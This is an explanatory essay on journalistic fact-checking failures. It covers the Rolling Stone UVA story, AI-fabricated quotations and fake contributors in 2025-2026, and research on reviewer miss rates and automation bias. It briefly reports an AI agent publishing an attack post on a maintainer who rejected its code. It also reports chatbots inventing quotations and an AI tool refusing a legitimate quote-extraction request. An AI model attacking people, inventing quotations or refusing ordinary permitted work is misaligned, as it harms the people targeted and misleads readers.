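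The published story called the lifeguard "Drew" and the friends "Randall", "Cindy" and "Andy". Readers usually assume that a magazine using a pseudonym knows the real name, but Rolling Stone did not know the full name of any of the four and had not confirmed that the lifeguard existed. Woods told the Columbia investigators that he had wanted to protect the friends from embarrassment. That may be true, but the pseudonyms also made the missing interviews much harder to notice, and the statement that "Randall" had declined to be interviewed implied that the magazine had tried to reach him.

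### How the story came apart

The journalist Richard Bradley was among the first to doubt the story publicly, and he had only the published text to work from. Bradley (2015), in *In the End, It’s All About Rape Culture—or the Lack Thereof*, argues that the story was unfit to publish as reported even if Jackie was telling the truth. This argument is stronger than saying that her account sounded unlikely, because a reader can't tell from the text whether an attack happened but can sometimes see that an article depends on one person.

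Reporters at The Washington Post and elsewhere began asking whether Erdely had spoken to the accused men. Woods told the Post that the magazine had not reached them but had "verified their existence", and added, "We knew who they were." He later admitted in his declaration that the last statement was incorrect.

Erdely had meanwhile started to worry. The day before Thanksgiving she asked Jackie again for the lifeguard's surname, promising not to publish it. Jackie gave one but wasn't sure how to spell it. Erdely couldn't connect the name with the pool or the fraternity. After a late-night call with Jackie on 4 December, she emailed her editors at 1:54 a.m. with the subject line "our worst nightmare". They had been planning to publish a full defence of the article that day.

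Instead, the magazine posted a note saying that it had misplaced its trust in Jackie. Critics objected that this blamed her, and Dana wrote that evening that the failure was "on us – not on her". The Post published its own findings the same day in Shapiro (2014), *Key elements of Rolling Stone’s U-Va. gang rape allegations in doubt*. According to TheWrap's *Rolling Stone UVA Rape Controversy*, the Post's reporters had found a former lifeguard with a name similar to the one Jackie used. He said he had never met her in person and did not belong to the fraternity. Five days later the Post published interviews with the three friends, one of whom said "it didn't happen that way at all" (WTOP, 2014).

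### Whether deference to Jackie caused the failure

Erdely and her editors concluded that their main mistake was accommodating Jackie too much because she described herself as the survivor of a terrible crime. "We honored too many of her requests," Woods said. Trauma specialists do advise journalists to give survivors some control over how they tell their stories. Erdely also feared that Jackie would withdraw if Erdely worked around her, and Jackie did stop answering messages for about two weeks after Erdely pressed her for the surname.

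The Columbia report countered that the magazine had skipped important checks that Jackie never asked it to skip. She did not ask Erdely to stay away from the three friends or to keep details from the fraternity. She said she was uncomfortable with Erdely contacting the lifeguard, but she never made her cooperation depend on leaving him unidentified. Reporters are ordinarily supposed to show people damaging claims about them and give them enough detail to respond, and that practice would have covered both the friends and the fraternity.

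The reply is convincing for the fraternity, where deference explains almost nothing. Erdely's fear of losing Jackie probably mattered with the friends, even though Jackie had set no condition. The editors' account fits the lifeguard best, and some journalism professors thought the magazine's choice there was defensible. Woods quotes Helen Benedict of Columbia, who told The New York Times that a reporter writing about a university's response to a mugging would not be expected to interview the mugger. Her comparison supports leaving out the accused man's response, but it does not justify hiding from readers that the magazine had failed to identify him.

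The review suggests an alternative that would have respected Jackie without relying on her alone. Kristen Lombardi, who reported on campus assaults for the Center for Public Integrity, told women from the start that she would need documents and interviews with everyone involved, including the accused. She let them choose the time and pace of their own interviews. If a woman was not ready for that kind of reporting, Lombardi was prepared to drop her story.

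### The retraction, the lawsuits and what stayed the same

After interviewing about 70 people, the Charlottesville police reported in March 2015 that they had found "no substantive basis" for the account in the article. The police chief added that something terrible could still have happened to Jackie that night. Rolling Stone formally retracted the article on 5 April and replaced it online with the Columbia review.

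Eramo sued for defamation. The jury had to decide whether the defendants acted with actual malice, which in American law means publishing a statement while knowing it is false or seriously doubting that it is true. Fortune (2016) reported that in November 2016 the jury awarded her $3 million, with $2 million against Erdely and $1 million against the magazine. Rolling Stone had agreed beforehand to cover Erdely's share, according to Virginia Magazine's *Jury Awards $3M in Rolling Stone Suit* (2016).

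The jury did not hold the magazine liable for the original publication. *Eramo v. Rolling Stone*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that the liability came from adding the December editor's note, which counted as republishing the article after the editors had lost confidence in it. Media organisations objected that such notes serve the public. Rolling Stone challenged the verdict, and the two sides settled in April 2017.

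The fraternity, which had sued for more than $25 million according to Insurance Journal (2017), also settled that year, for $1.65 million. A judge dismissed a third suit, by three former members, in June 2016, but an appeals court revived part of it in 2017, and the magazine settled it too.

Rolling Stone ended Erdely's contract. Woods was still deputy managing editor when he signed his declaration in July 2016. The Columbia investigators had urged the magazine to consider banning pseudonyms and to set firm rules for contacting people it portrayed badly and giving them the details. The magazine said it would adopt the review's recommendations, but its senior editors told the investigators that their systems did not need to change. "We just have to do what we've always done," Dana said, and avoid repeating the mistake. PressThink (2015) calls this response "amazing". McPherson was "one hundred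 percent" sure that the magazine's policies had not failed.

She may have been right that the decisions were unusual, but the policies had allowed them. Dana, Woods and McPherson all said they decided whether to use pseudonyms case by case, without any special review. The Columbia report called for checkers to have the power to challenge senior editors and to use it more assertively. It did not propose letting a checker hold back an article, so an editor could still have overruled a checker in Garber-Paul's position.

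## Invented quotations and fake authors: AI errors in print, 2025 to 2026

Sabrina Rubin Erdely trusted one source for "A Rape on Campus" and didn't call the people who could have contradicted her, though she made nothing up herself. In 2025 and 2026 several writers made a similar mistake by trusting an AI model, publishing quotations it had generated and attributing them to real people who had never said them. Newsrooms also bought articles from contributors who used false names or claimed interviews that never happened, and the text often seemed to come from a model.

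### Ars Technica and the misquoted blog post

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. He took the account to be an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. A post attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's website, and he described the episode on his blog. Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter at Ars Technica, a technology site owned by Condé Nast, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, covered the story there on 13 February.

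The article attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one, in which he supposedly warned that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". In another, he supposedly worried that false content about a person could enter the permanent public record. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called them "nice quotes". They suited his argument, and an editor reading the article would have had no reason to question them.

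Shambaugh guessed that the writers had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotations, and that it had generated plausible ones because it couldn't open the page. His blog blocks AI tools from collecting its text, and he had spent part of the previous day trying to turn the block off.

Edwards gave a different explanation on Bluesky two days later. He said he had been working from bed with a fever and wanted exact passages from the blog post for his outline, so he tried an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tool refused because the post's mention of harassment violated a content policy, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026). Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. During that exchange he picked up a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, and he put it in the article as a quotation without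 checking it against the blog.

Edwards's account is more likely to be right, since he was there and Shambaugh was guessing, though it rests on Edwards's word. It is also more worrying. If a blocked page had caused the error, writers could avoid it by giving the model the full text, but Edwards says he did that and still ended up with words Shambaugh never wrote.

Ars Technica published the article at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time and removed it at 4:22 p.m., according to the retraction notice in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026). The error was online for 102 minutes, much less time than in the other cases here. The man misquoted in the article was following the coverage closely and had a blog where he could object. Ars Technica had not contacted him before publication. Searching his post for any of the quoted sentences would have taken a few seconds.

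Ars Technica already had a rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it was clearly labelled and there for demonstration. "That rule is not optional, and it was not followed here," Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, wrote in his apology. But writers can follow such a rule only if they know which words came from a model. Orland, who Edwards said had no part in the error, said that he had always followed it "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published". Fisher called the quotations "fabricated", but if Edwards's account is right, they were hallucinations, because Edwards didn't know they were false.

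Fisher said that his staff had reviewed recent work and found no other problems. His note appeared two days after the article, so the review was small or very fast. By 28 February, Edwards's biography on the site was in the past tense, and Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job. The site's creative director promised readers a guide to how its journalists use AI. He described the other measures only as "appropriate internal steps", so readers could not tell whether anyone would now check quotations against their sources.

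### *The Future of Truth*: five rounds of editing

There is much more time to check a book than a Friday afternoon news story. Steven Rosenbaum, who runs a nonprofit called the Sustainable Media Center, spent four years on *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe. It came out in May 2026. Five days later Benjamin Mullin, a media reporter at The New York Times, asked him for the citation for a quotation that the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Two days after that, the Times reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI.

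Rosenbaum first admitted to a "handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes", Futurism reported. The number had grown to 26 by October, when he gave his own account in Fortune. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors and proofreaders questioned him and challenged citations. The book now has more than 400 citations.

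These figures show that people worked hard on the text, but a tracked change records only that somebody altered it. An editor can tighten the sentence before a quotation, fix the quotation's punctuation and ask whether it belongs in the chapter without seeing its source. Rereading the page gives the editor no further independent evidence that the quotation is real.

The editing did catch some hallucinations. Rosenbaum remembers web links that led nowhere, false DOIs (the permanent codes that identify academic papers) and quotations with no source. He found these "easy to spot and squash". The ones that remained "read cleanly", he said. Catching the obvious errors probably made matters worse, since it suggested that hallucinations were a nuisance that an attentive editor would notice.

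Suppose a draft contains 100 false quotations, of which 80 look odd and 20 look normal. Editors who catch 75 of the odd ones and one of the normal ones have removed about three-quarters of the errors, and may well feel that their system works. But 24 false quotations remain, and 19 of them are the kind the editors almost never notice.

Rosenbaum also says that AI tools "fixed" some quotations while he was editing. If so, a quotation could be accurate when an editor first checked it and wrong in the printed book, so the only safe time to compare quotations with their sources is after the last edit. His explanation is plausible for words that somebody really said, but it can't account for invented quotations.

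Rosenbaum knew that chatbots could invent quotations. Lasica reports in *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room* that Rosenbaum would often give ChatGPT a transcript, ask for five good quotations and get some that were not in it. He had disclosed his use of ChatGPT and Claude in the acknowledgments, but readers could not tell from this which of the book's quotations to doubt. Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Future of Lies* (2026) calls his failure to check the output "beyond the pale".

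For the new edition, Rosenbaum texted Kara Swisher, a technology journalist whom the book had misquoted, to confirm her words. Texting a source takes about a minute and provides independent evidence. In his Fortune essay, however, he relied on ChatGPT to establish OpenAI's position on truth and printed its answer, credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of its developer's position.

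### Summaries printed as speech

Two other journalists asked AI tools to summarise or find material, then treated the output as a record of what people had said.

Peter Vandermeersch had been editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC and had run the Irish business of its owner, Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became the company's "Journalism and Society" fellow, a job that included exploring the responsible use of AI in newsrooms. NRC investigated his newsletter and found fake quotations in 15 of its 53 editions, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026), and Mediahuis suspended him in March 2026. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) puts the number of fake quotations in the dozens.

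The discovery began when Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, suspected AI errors in the edition where Vandermeersch wrote about a Columbia University project on the future of journalism. He contacted the people behind the project. The edition quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists, none of whom appeared anywhere in the project. One of the eight wrote about this in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). The writer did not recognise the quotation but spent some time searching for it, in case it came from a forgotten talk. Google's AI summary pointed to a speech by somebody else.

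Vandermeersch said he had used AI tools to summarise reports and had trusted the summaries. The Journal names ChatGPT and Perplexity among the tools. In his apology he said he "wrongly put words into people's mouths" that he should have presented as paraphrases. CJR's writer objects that there was nothing to paraphrase, because these people had not said anything of the kind in the project. That seems right for those eight. A paraphrase would have been just as false, and harder to disprove, because there would be no exact words to search for.

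The New York Times made a similar error in an article of 14 April 2026 about Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, winning a parliamentary majority. It quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, as calling members who had left his party "turncoats" and urging them to resign their seats that night. He had supposedly said this in a speech in March. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the article also ran in print, on page A7.

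A reader called Iris looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the remark. The next day Iris asked the reporter, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, who ran the paper's Canadian bureau, about it on Bluesky. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days after the question. According to Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, the paper said the correction was delayed because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly.

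When the Times abolished its public editor in 2017, its publisher argued that readers on the internet would together make a better watchdog. Iris supports half of his argument, since one reader with no special access did in a day what the paper's editors had not done. But the question went to an account that its owner rarely opened, and nobody else at the paper seems to have been responsible for checking it.

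According to the Times, Stevis-Gridneff had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool gave her links to a video of a speech, along with a summary of his comments that looked like a transcript. She could have checked the quotation by opening the video. In the genuine quotation that replaced the false one, Poilievre says more mildly and legalistically that voters "should be able to petition to throw them out". It comes from a speech in April, so the date was wrong as well.

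The correction said that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. The Times's policy also requires editors to review any work that involves generative AI, but the correction did not mention editors. After the incident, the paper sent all its freelancers a reminder of its AI rules. In *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, Pugliese interprets the reminder as a response to the incident, though the paper called it periodic. If it was a response, it went to the wrong people, because the reporter was a staff bureau chief.

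### Books and authors that did not exist

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with books they had not written. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, admitted using AI to produce it. He had written the list for King Features, a Hearst company that supplied material to newspapers. Cyca reports that King Features ended its relationship with him. An editor could have exposed the list by looking up the titles in a library catalogue. Each paper may have assumed that the supplier had checked the titles, much as the Spiegel TV crew assumed that Der Spiegel's checkers had verified the story of "Nadim".

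Some contributors' identities were also doubtful. In 2025, at least six publications, including Wired and Business Insider, removed articles by a freelancer called "Margaux Blanchard" because they were probably invented by AI. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, says that Wired caught Blanchard through an invoice that did not match the name. The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, says that the wider fraud emerged only after Jacob Furedi, editor of a publication called Dispatch, received a suspicious pitch and looked into the writer's earlier work. Both accounts can be true, because Wired could have known about its own article without knowing about the rest. Business Insider later quietly removed at least 34 essays under 13 different bylines.

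An invoice also exposed the author of a column in the Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news site, in 2026. An editor there checked other submissions and pulled three more columns with similar signs before they ran, according to Press Gazette. He did not rely on AI-detection software because he considers it unreliable.

Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local, carried out the most thorough investigation of such a contributor. In September 2025 he asked freelancers for story ideas about private health care in Canada. A writer called Victoria Goldiee proposed an article on "membership medicine" and said she had already interviewed several people, including Danielle Martin, a Toronto doctor. Her pitch included a good quotation from Martin. She listed articles in The Guardian, The Cut and Architectural Digest, and said she had written for three Canadian publications. The magazine decided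 to commission her.

Hune-Brown only then began to look more closely. He wondered why anyone would do so much reporting before knowing she would be paid. A search for Goldiee's name alongside the Canadian publications found nothing. The magazine contacted Martin, who had never heard of her. When Hune-Brown asked Goldiee for examples of her work, she sent a link to a newsletter by The Walrus that did not carry her name. The Walrus confirmed that she didn't write it.

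He then worked through her published articles and emailed the people quoted in them. Outrider, an environmental nonprofit, had quoted a "Professor of Psychology" at Pennsylvania State University who was actually a professor of communications and had not spoken to any reporter about the research in question. In October the design magazine Dwell had run an article on decorating the corners of a room, quoting ten leading designers and architects from around the world. Several said they had never talked to Goldiee. The Journal of the Law Society of Scotland had quoted a retired professor, Elaine Sutherland, who did not remember any contact with her.

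Sutherland found the quotation unsettling because it matched her real opinions and was, she wrote, "the sort of thing I might say". Sally Augustin, whom Dwell had quoted, found no trace of Goldiee in her inbox but couldn't be completely sure that they had never spoken. She was happy for the words to stay in print. The journal's editor, Joshua King, said that the quotations had raised no suspicion because they were "what I would have expected those quoted to have said". He was judging the quotations by their plausibility, and text generated by a model usually sounds plausible.

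Hune-Brown reached Goldiee by phone, and she told him that a personal assistant had interviewed Martin. When he mentioned that Sutherland denied speaking to her, she hung up and never replied to him again. Outrider, Dwell, The Guardian and the Scottish journal removed her articles after he contacted them, and King apologised to his readers. The Local has since published an AI policy in which it promises that real people write and edit its stories. The promise is useful to readers, but The Local's editors had also believed that Goldiee's pitch came from a real person.

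Hune-Brown did not prove that a model wrote Goldiee's work, and he never learned who she was. At least one of her interviews, with the actor Nico Santos for Vogue Philippines, was genuine, according to Santos's publicist. But several editors already had doubts about her. PS, a lifestyle site, had taken down two of her articles for borrowing too heavily from others, and its former editor told Hune-Brown that he was the third editor to ask about her in a couple of months. Other publications kept printing her work. At the Times, Jonathan Landman's warning about Jayson Blair had failed to reach editors in the same company, and editors at rival magazines have even less reason to warn each other.

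In a newer form of the problem, the fabrication comes from the source instead of the writer. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, September 2026) describes "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", an art therapist from Cyprus who had appeared in the media more than 30 times in the preceding months, advising on self-care, retirement and home offices. Waugh could not verify that she existed, found no trace of her practice online, and thought that her photograph and much of her output were AI-generated. All her profiles led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Qwoted, a service that puts journalists in touch with experts, removed her after her details proved false.

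A reporter could have quoted Nicolaou's email accurately, and a checker who compared the article with the email would have found no mistake. A checker who wrote back to the same address would probably have received a confirmation. Stephen Glass had to record voicemail messages and enlist his brother to make his sources seem real. Whoever ran the Nicolaou profile made her seem real for dozens of articles by reporters who did not know about the deception.

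### Who found the errors

| Case | Who found the error, and how | What the text had already passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | Shambaugh, the person quoted, read the article | A second bylined writer and a written AI policy |
| *The Future of Truth* | A reporter at The New York Times asked for a citation | Five editorial rounds |
| Vandermeersch's newsletter | A freelance journalist looked for the quotations | His own judgement as a former editor-in-chief |
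| Poilievre quotation | A reader looked up the speeches | Editing at a paper whose policy requires editors to review AI-assisted work |
| "Margaux Blanchard" | Wired received an invoice in another name; the editor of Dispatch investigated a pitch | Editing at six or more publications |
| Mississippi Free Press column | The paper received an invoice in another name | Editing of an opinion column |
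| "Victoria Goldiee" | An editor at The Local wrote to the people quoted | Editing at Dwell, Outrider and a law journal, among others |
| "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" | A trade publication tried to verify her identity | A service for finding experts, then reporters and editors at many outlets |

Rivals and readers also find errors. Isthmus, a news organisation in Madison, Wisconsin, broke the story of an AI-generated article by a reporter at another outlet in the city, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?*. A reader contacted the Times about a freelance book review from February 2026, and the reviewer, Alex Preston, admitted to using an AI tool, which had reproduced parts of a review in The Guardian. That error was easier to prove than most in the table because the original text existed and anyone could compare the two.

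The people who found these errors did so because they had something else to compare the words with, not because they were better readers than the editors who missed them. Shambaugh knew what he had written, Iris had the March speeches, and Hune-Brown had replies from the designers. Reading still had some value, since an odd pitch led Furedi to investigate. But the odd phrasing in Goldiee's pitch became obvious to Hune-Brown only after he learned that Martin did not know her.

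An invoice can expose a fake author, who can invent a biography and ten interviews but usually needs a real account to receive the money. Somebody at Wired and somebody at the Mississippi Free Press had both the byline and the payment details, whereas the assistant who processed Blair's receipts did not know his assignments. Comparing the byline with the payment details takes almost no work, but the invoice may arrive after publication, and the comparison would not catch a swindler who writes under a real name.

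### How these cases differ from the earlier scandals

Janet Cooke, Glass, Blair and Claas Relotius knew that their stories were false. Edwards, Rosenbaum and Vandermeersch say they did not, and the Times implies the same of Stevis-Gridneff by describing a summary that looked like a transcript. These explanations are convenient, and Blair also claimed an honest mistake, saying he had mixed up his notes.

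They are more believable here because of what the writers chose to quote. Blair's invented interviews were private, and a relative of Jessica Lynch might never see the article. Edwards attributed his quotations to a public blog post by a man at the centre of a popular story, who was certain to read about himself. A journalist who wanted to invent a quotation safely would be unlikely to choose that post, or a speech by the leader of Canada's opposition. Goldiee's case is different because she told an editor she had carried out interviews that the people concerned denied. Even if a model wrote the quotations, she must have known that claim was false.

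This difference matters for checking because a writer who does not know that a quotation is false has no reason to forge evidence for it. The book's collapse began when Mullin asked Rosenbaum for a citation. Glass would have answered the same question with a fake business card and a voicemail greeting. Editors who rejected such questions as insulting, or as useless against a determined liar, now have much more reason to ask them, since most of the writers they ask will want to know the answer as much as they do.

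An honest writer is harder to suspect than a fabricator. Relotius's stories worried some colleagues because nobody could be that lucky so often, but Edwards had no such pattern. He covered AI for a living, Rosenbaum had written a book on the subject, and Vandermeersch's employer paid him to think about it. All three knew that models hallucinate, yet each at some point treated a model's words as a person's without opening the source to check.

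The recent AI errors also leave less to investigate. Bill Green could trace Cooke's story through memos, drafts and her editors' memories, and Der Spiegel eventually had Relotius's email account. For the recent errors, the public mostly has a short statement from the writer or publisher. The Times would not tell Cyca which tool its reporter had used, or whether reporters may publish AI-generated text once they have checked it.

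### The errors that nobody has found

These cases were all detected, so they can't show how often AI-generated falsehoods get into print. They also can't show that outsiders catch more than editors do, because when an editor deletes a false quotation before publication, there is no scandal and usually no record. The Local's story about Goldiee is known because Hune-Brown decided to write it. The Grind, another Toronto publication, postponed an issue after a flood of AI-generated pitches about fictitious people and places, but most newsrooms would simply have rejected the pitches.

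The known cases probably also overrepresent errors that are easy to expose or fun to report. Poilievre's speeches and Shambaugh's blog were public, unlike most interviews. Irony also attracts coverage. A book on truth with invented quotations made the front page, but a gardening book with the same number might not have made the news. The known cases therefore don't show that writers on AI are especially prone to these errors.

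People misquoted by a model may complain even less often than the sources in Scott Maier's study did, because the words tend to sound right. Augustin had no objection to the words attributed to her, and CJR's writer had to search before ruling out a forgotten remark. Cyca adds that some sources won't want to challenge a powerful newspaper, and that journalists may keep quiet about a possible future employer.

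Some publications also repair errors with little or no notice. The Sacramento Bee produced an article with an AI tool from its owner, McClatchy, then changed the published text without a correction. CJR calls this an apparent breach of company policy. A McClatchy executive replied that journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed it was factual, and that an editor had only found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. In December 2026 the Washington Sun announced that it had removed some stories and cut suspected AI text from others, but it gave the total only as "a number of recent stories", according to Editor & Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026).

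Vandermeersch's newsletter is the only case with a measurable error rate, because someone counted both the editions with false quotations and those without. False quotations appeared in 28 percent of editions. That rate applies only to his work, which investigators examined because they already had reason to doubt it, and they could count only the quotations they managed to trace. Goldiee's Guardian essay about discovering underground music in England contained no quotations, so Hune-Brown had nobody to email about it and could not establish whether any of it had happened.

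## Why one reviewer misses errors and when a second one helps

Newsroom scandals can't show what share of false claims editors miss, because nobody knows how many false claims there were. Experimenters can measure it by planting errors and counting how many people notice. Their results fit into a simple formula:

Escaped errors = claims × error rate × miss rate

The error rate is the share of claims that are false, and the miss rate is the share of those false claims that the reviewer lets through. For example, if 2 percent of 1,000 claims are false, a reviewer who catches 70 percent of those 20 false claims has a miss rate of 30 percent and lets 6 through. A more accurate model lowers the error rate and better checking lowers the miss rate, but a newsroom that uses AI to publish twice as much doubles the number of claims.

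### Planted errors in medical papers

A 70 percent catch rate would be very good for peer reviewers, the researchers who assess papers for scientific journals. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) studied 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The researchers took three published reports of medical trials, removed anything that identified the authors and added errors, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review, gives the results. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one. On average, a reviewer found between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors. At that rate, a reviewer would miss 13 or 14 of the 20 false claims in the example instead of 6.

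Peer reviewers need judgement to spot a flaw in a trial's design, but an editor can check a quotation by looking for it in the source. An editor who opened every source would probably do much better than the BMJ's reviewers, though one who read only the article might do worse.

Schroter and her colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to one of two training groups or to a control group. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing. A newsroom that trains its editors only once to check AI output may therefore see little benefit after six months.

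### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The BMJ's reviewers had nine major errors to find in every paper. False claims are much rarer in good AI output, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they're looking for when it rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated this for visual search in 2005. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which cites their experiment among others, reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of searches or fewer.

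Experts have the same problem. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes how Wolfe and other colleagues tested specialists who read mammograms. The specialists missed 30 percent of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a test where many of the images showed cancer.

This matters for AI because a better model makes errors rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that the mammogram percentages applied to text. An old model gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and the editor misses 12 percent of them, so 12 are published. A new model gets only 20 wrong, but the editor misses 30 percent, so 6 are published. The new model makes one-fifth as many errors, but the number published only halves. Readers are still better off with the new model, though the editor contributes less.

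Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of searches in which targets were common and telling people how they had done, though this also led to more false alarms. A newsroom could try something similar by planting false quotations in practice drafts and showing editors which ones they missed.

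### Automation bias in a flight simulator

In those studies, people searched without help. Automation bias becomes possible once a machine also offers an answer, as a model does when it summarises a speech or marks the doubtful sentences in a draft. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied this problem with colleagues for several years. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, separates omission errors from commission errors. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that the machine failed to flag, and a commission error by following a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

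In one experiment, 80 students worked alone at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a certain point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

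The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those 6, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave 6 wrong instructions, and the students who had it followed an average of 3.92 of them. Almost a quarter of these students followed all 6, although a look at the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong.

These students relied on the aid even though they guessed that it was right only about 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right 94 percent of the time. This suggests that a warning that "AI can make mistakes" will do little for an editor who already knows this.

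Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. Similarly, an AI tool that flags suspicious claims might reduce a newsroom's total errors even as editors become worse at noticing the ones it doesn't flag. A newsroom that looked only at the total would not see that decline.

### What a second reviewer should achieve, and what pairs did

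A second reviewer can catch errors the first one misses, but the benefit depends heavily on how the two reviewers affect each other. In the illustrative example, the first reviewer misses 6 false claims. If the second also catches 70 percent and works independently, an average of 1.8 of those 6 get through.

| Arrangement | Calculation | False claims that escape |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 70 percent | 20 × 0.3 | 6 |
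| A second, independent reviewer who also catches 70 percent | 20 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 1.8 |
| A second reviewer who repeats the first verdict half the time | (6 × 0.5) + (6 × 0.5 × 0.3) | 3.9 |
| Two reviewers who both relax and catch 45 percent each | 20 × 0.55 × 0.55 | About 6 |

In the last row, the newsroom pays two people and gets the result it would have had from one.

Skitka's group tested pairs directly in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000). In the study, 48 students used the simulator alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. The researchers told both members of each pair that they were responsible for watching the displays. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number.

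This doesn't prove that a second person is useless. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had to do 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for other cockpit duties. A co-pilot without that extra work might have noticed more, though a second editor usually has other work too. Both students were also watching the same aid, so neither had a chance to form a judgment before getting its output.

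The researchers also varied what they told crews about checking the aid. Crews followed an average of 3.84 of its 6 wrong instructions when told only that they could check it, and 3.31 when told that they must. A third group learned how people come to make omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the others. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction had no significant effect, and nothing the researchers tried reduced omission errors. Explaining the problem thus worked better than ordering crews to check, though the crews who received the explanation still followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions.

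Pairs may also do badly because people often put in less effort when they share a task, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The editors of "Jimmy's World" relied on one another in much the same way.

Telling people they will have to answer for their work may not be enough to prevent this. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This could mean that feeling accountable makes people careful, or that careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

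### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have much more experience with second checks than newsrooms do. Many require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how they had checked it then compared the dose with the patient's records to find errors.

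The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses completed more than 93 percent of these checks. But only 36, or 1 percent of the required total, were independent. Nearly all the rest were "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for instance by saying what the dose should be before asking her colleague to confirm it.

Required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. Primed checks may therefore still reduce errors, and the study included far too few independent checks to measure how well those work. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours of nursing time for every thousand doses.

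The results were better when nurses could choose whether to double-check. They did so for 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and for those the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a particular doubt, and her colleague takes it more seriously than a routine request. Or careful nurses may ask for more checks and would have made fewer errors anyway. The researchers did not assign the checks at random, so they could not separate these explanations.

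Other hospital evidence is mixed. An audit of medication errors, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful when staff had double-checked the medicine. But a systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it covered had not defined independent checking or examined whether staff did it.

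Hospital records don't settle the matter either. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a documented double-check may not have been independent, and lists heavy workloads, interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to double-checking. Newsroom records have the same problem, as the five editorial rounds on Steven Rosenbaum's book showed.

### When two reviewers miss the same things

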